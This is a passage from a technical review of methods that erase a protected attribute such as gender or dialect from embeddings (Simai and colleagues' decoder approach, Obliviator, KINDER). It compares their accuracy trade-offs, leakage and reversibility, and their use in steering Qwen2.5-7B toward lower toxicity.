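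Simai and colleagues make a further assumption for their results on steering, and it rules out the crossed code. The assumption holds, for example, if no two values of U are equally likely. Z is then a relabelling of U, so a user loses nothing on a target that depends only on U. Because U is independent of A, such a target has the same base rate in both groups, so the base-rate lower bound is also zero. The theory does not cover targets with different base rates, which cause most of the difficulty in this field.

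Simai and colleagues call the independence of U and A idealised, and they tested what happens without it. They built synthetic data from three numbers and made A depend increasingly on the first. A neural network could never guess A from Z better than chance. The first number became gradually harder to recover from Z, while the other two, which were unrelated to A, stayed easy to recover.

In the experiments, the method lost much less accuracy than Obliviator. On the BERT biographies it kept about 74 percent accuracy at the same level of gender leakage, compared with 61 and 56. They also compared the methods on the sentiment task, with the parity gap held near 0.03 and BERT as the encoder for all of them:

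| Method | Sentiment accuracy | Advantage over always answering "happy" |
|---|---|---|
| Simai and colleagues, no task labels | about 69% | 14 points |
| Obliviator, no task labels | about 60% | 5 points |
| Obliviator, with task labels | about 67% | 12 points |

The researchers ran five versions of each method and reported the one with the best trade-off, so a producer who trains once should expect somewhat worse results.

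Some information about A also survives. On the other tweet task, where the dialects are equally common, a neural network guessed dialect with 52.9 percent accuracy, but a simple nearest-neighbour method reached 57.3 percent. Used as a decision rule, the nearest-neighbour guesses would have a parity gap of about 0.15. On the same task, a statistical test detected dependence in none of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets, but in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000. Chance alone would produce about one detection in 20.

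### Steering with the same decoder

Given a different value of A, the decoder produces an embedding of the same text with the attribute changed. Simai and colleagues converted the embeddings of women's biographies this way, and a gender classifier trained on ordinary BERT embeddings labelled 99.9 percent of the results as male. Without retraining, a profession classifier was still right 78.2 percent of the time.

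They also used the decoder to make the language model Qwen2.5-7B less toxic. Replacing the model's internal state with the decoder's output ruined the text because of reconstruction errors, so they added only the difference between the non-toxic and toxic reconstructions to the original state. The average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the unedited model predicts the text, rose from 3.44 to 3.81.

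This experiment also tested whether an adversary who knows how an edit works could reverse it and recover the hidden attribute. After an edit that matches the two groups' averages and covariances, adversaries could tell toxic from non-toxic prompts 71.3 percent of the time. When they first undid the edit, their accuracy rose to 84.9 percent, close to the 86.8 percent for unedited states. Simai and colleagues' full replacement has no inverse, because it compresses each state to 512 numbers, and adversaries' accuracy stayed at 77.1 percent.

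### KINDER

*KINDER*, from November 2026, goes back to deleting directions from a list of nonlinear features. It computes between 128 and 1,024 random cosine functions of each embedding, which together approximate a Gaussian kernel. For each group, it then estimates "prototypes", which are the averages (first-order), covariances (second-order) and summaries of further moments (higher-order) of these features. It deletes the main directions in which the groups' prototypes differ. It needs to know people's groups to find those directions, but not to apply the edit to new people.

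The paper's main theorem states that the chosen prototypes agree across groups if the method deletes all of these directions. This follows almost directly from the construction. Such agreement is much weaker than independence, as the list (z, z²) shows. First-order KINDER would delete z² and keep z, so the averages would match, but squaring z would still reveal everyone's group. Adding second-order prototypes would delete z too, because its variance differs between the groups. This would leave nothing, even though the sign of z could have been kept safely.

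Full independence requires that any two groups with the same prototypes after the projection also have the same distribution after it. Averages and covariances are enough to determine a bell curve, but cosine features have a limited range, so they never follow one exactly. The paper acknowledges that this requirement is much stronger than what the main theorem needs.

In practice, the method falls short of independence. On tweets, the features' HSIC with dialect, scaled to 1 before editing, was 0.98 after first-order erasure, 0.69 after second-order and 0.43 after third-order.

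The paper bounds the prototype differences that remain when the producer works from a finite sample, but it has no theorem about task loss and measures accuracy only by experiment. On the biographies, accuracy rose from 80.1 to 82.1 percent over three runs, and the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.196 to 0.143. LEACE was less accurate, at 79.4 percent, but had a smaller gap, 0.130. The cosine features probably explain part of KINDER's gain, since they give a simple classifier nonlinear information it would otherwise lack. The researchers also chose the settings by accuracy on validation data, not by how well the settings hid the attribute.

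The loss of accuracy also depended on who trained the final model. A network trained together with KINDER predicted hospital deaths with 92.1 percent accuracy, slightly higher than without any erasure. A linear model fitted to the erased features was 79.8 percent accurate. Other erasure methods scored about the same with a linear model, so most of the drop probably comes from replacing the network's own final layers. A producer who sells finished features can't avoid that drop by training everything together, because the buyer chooses the final model.
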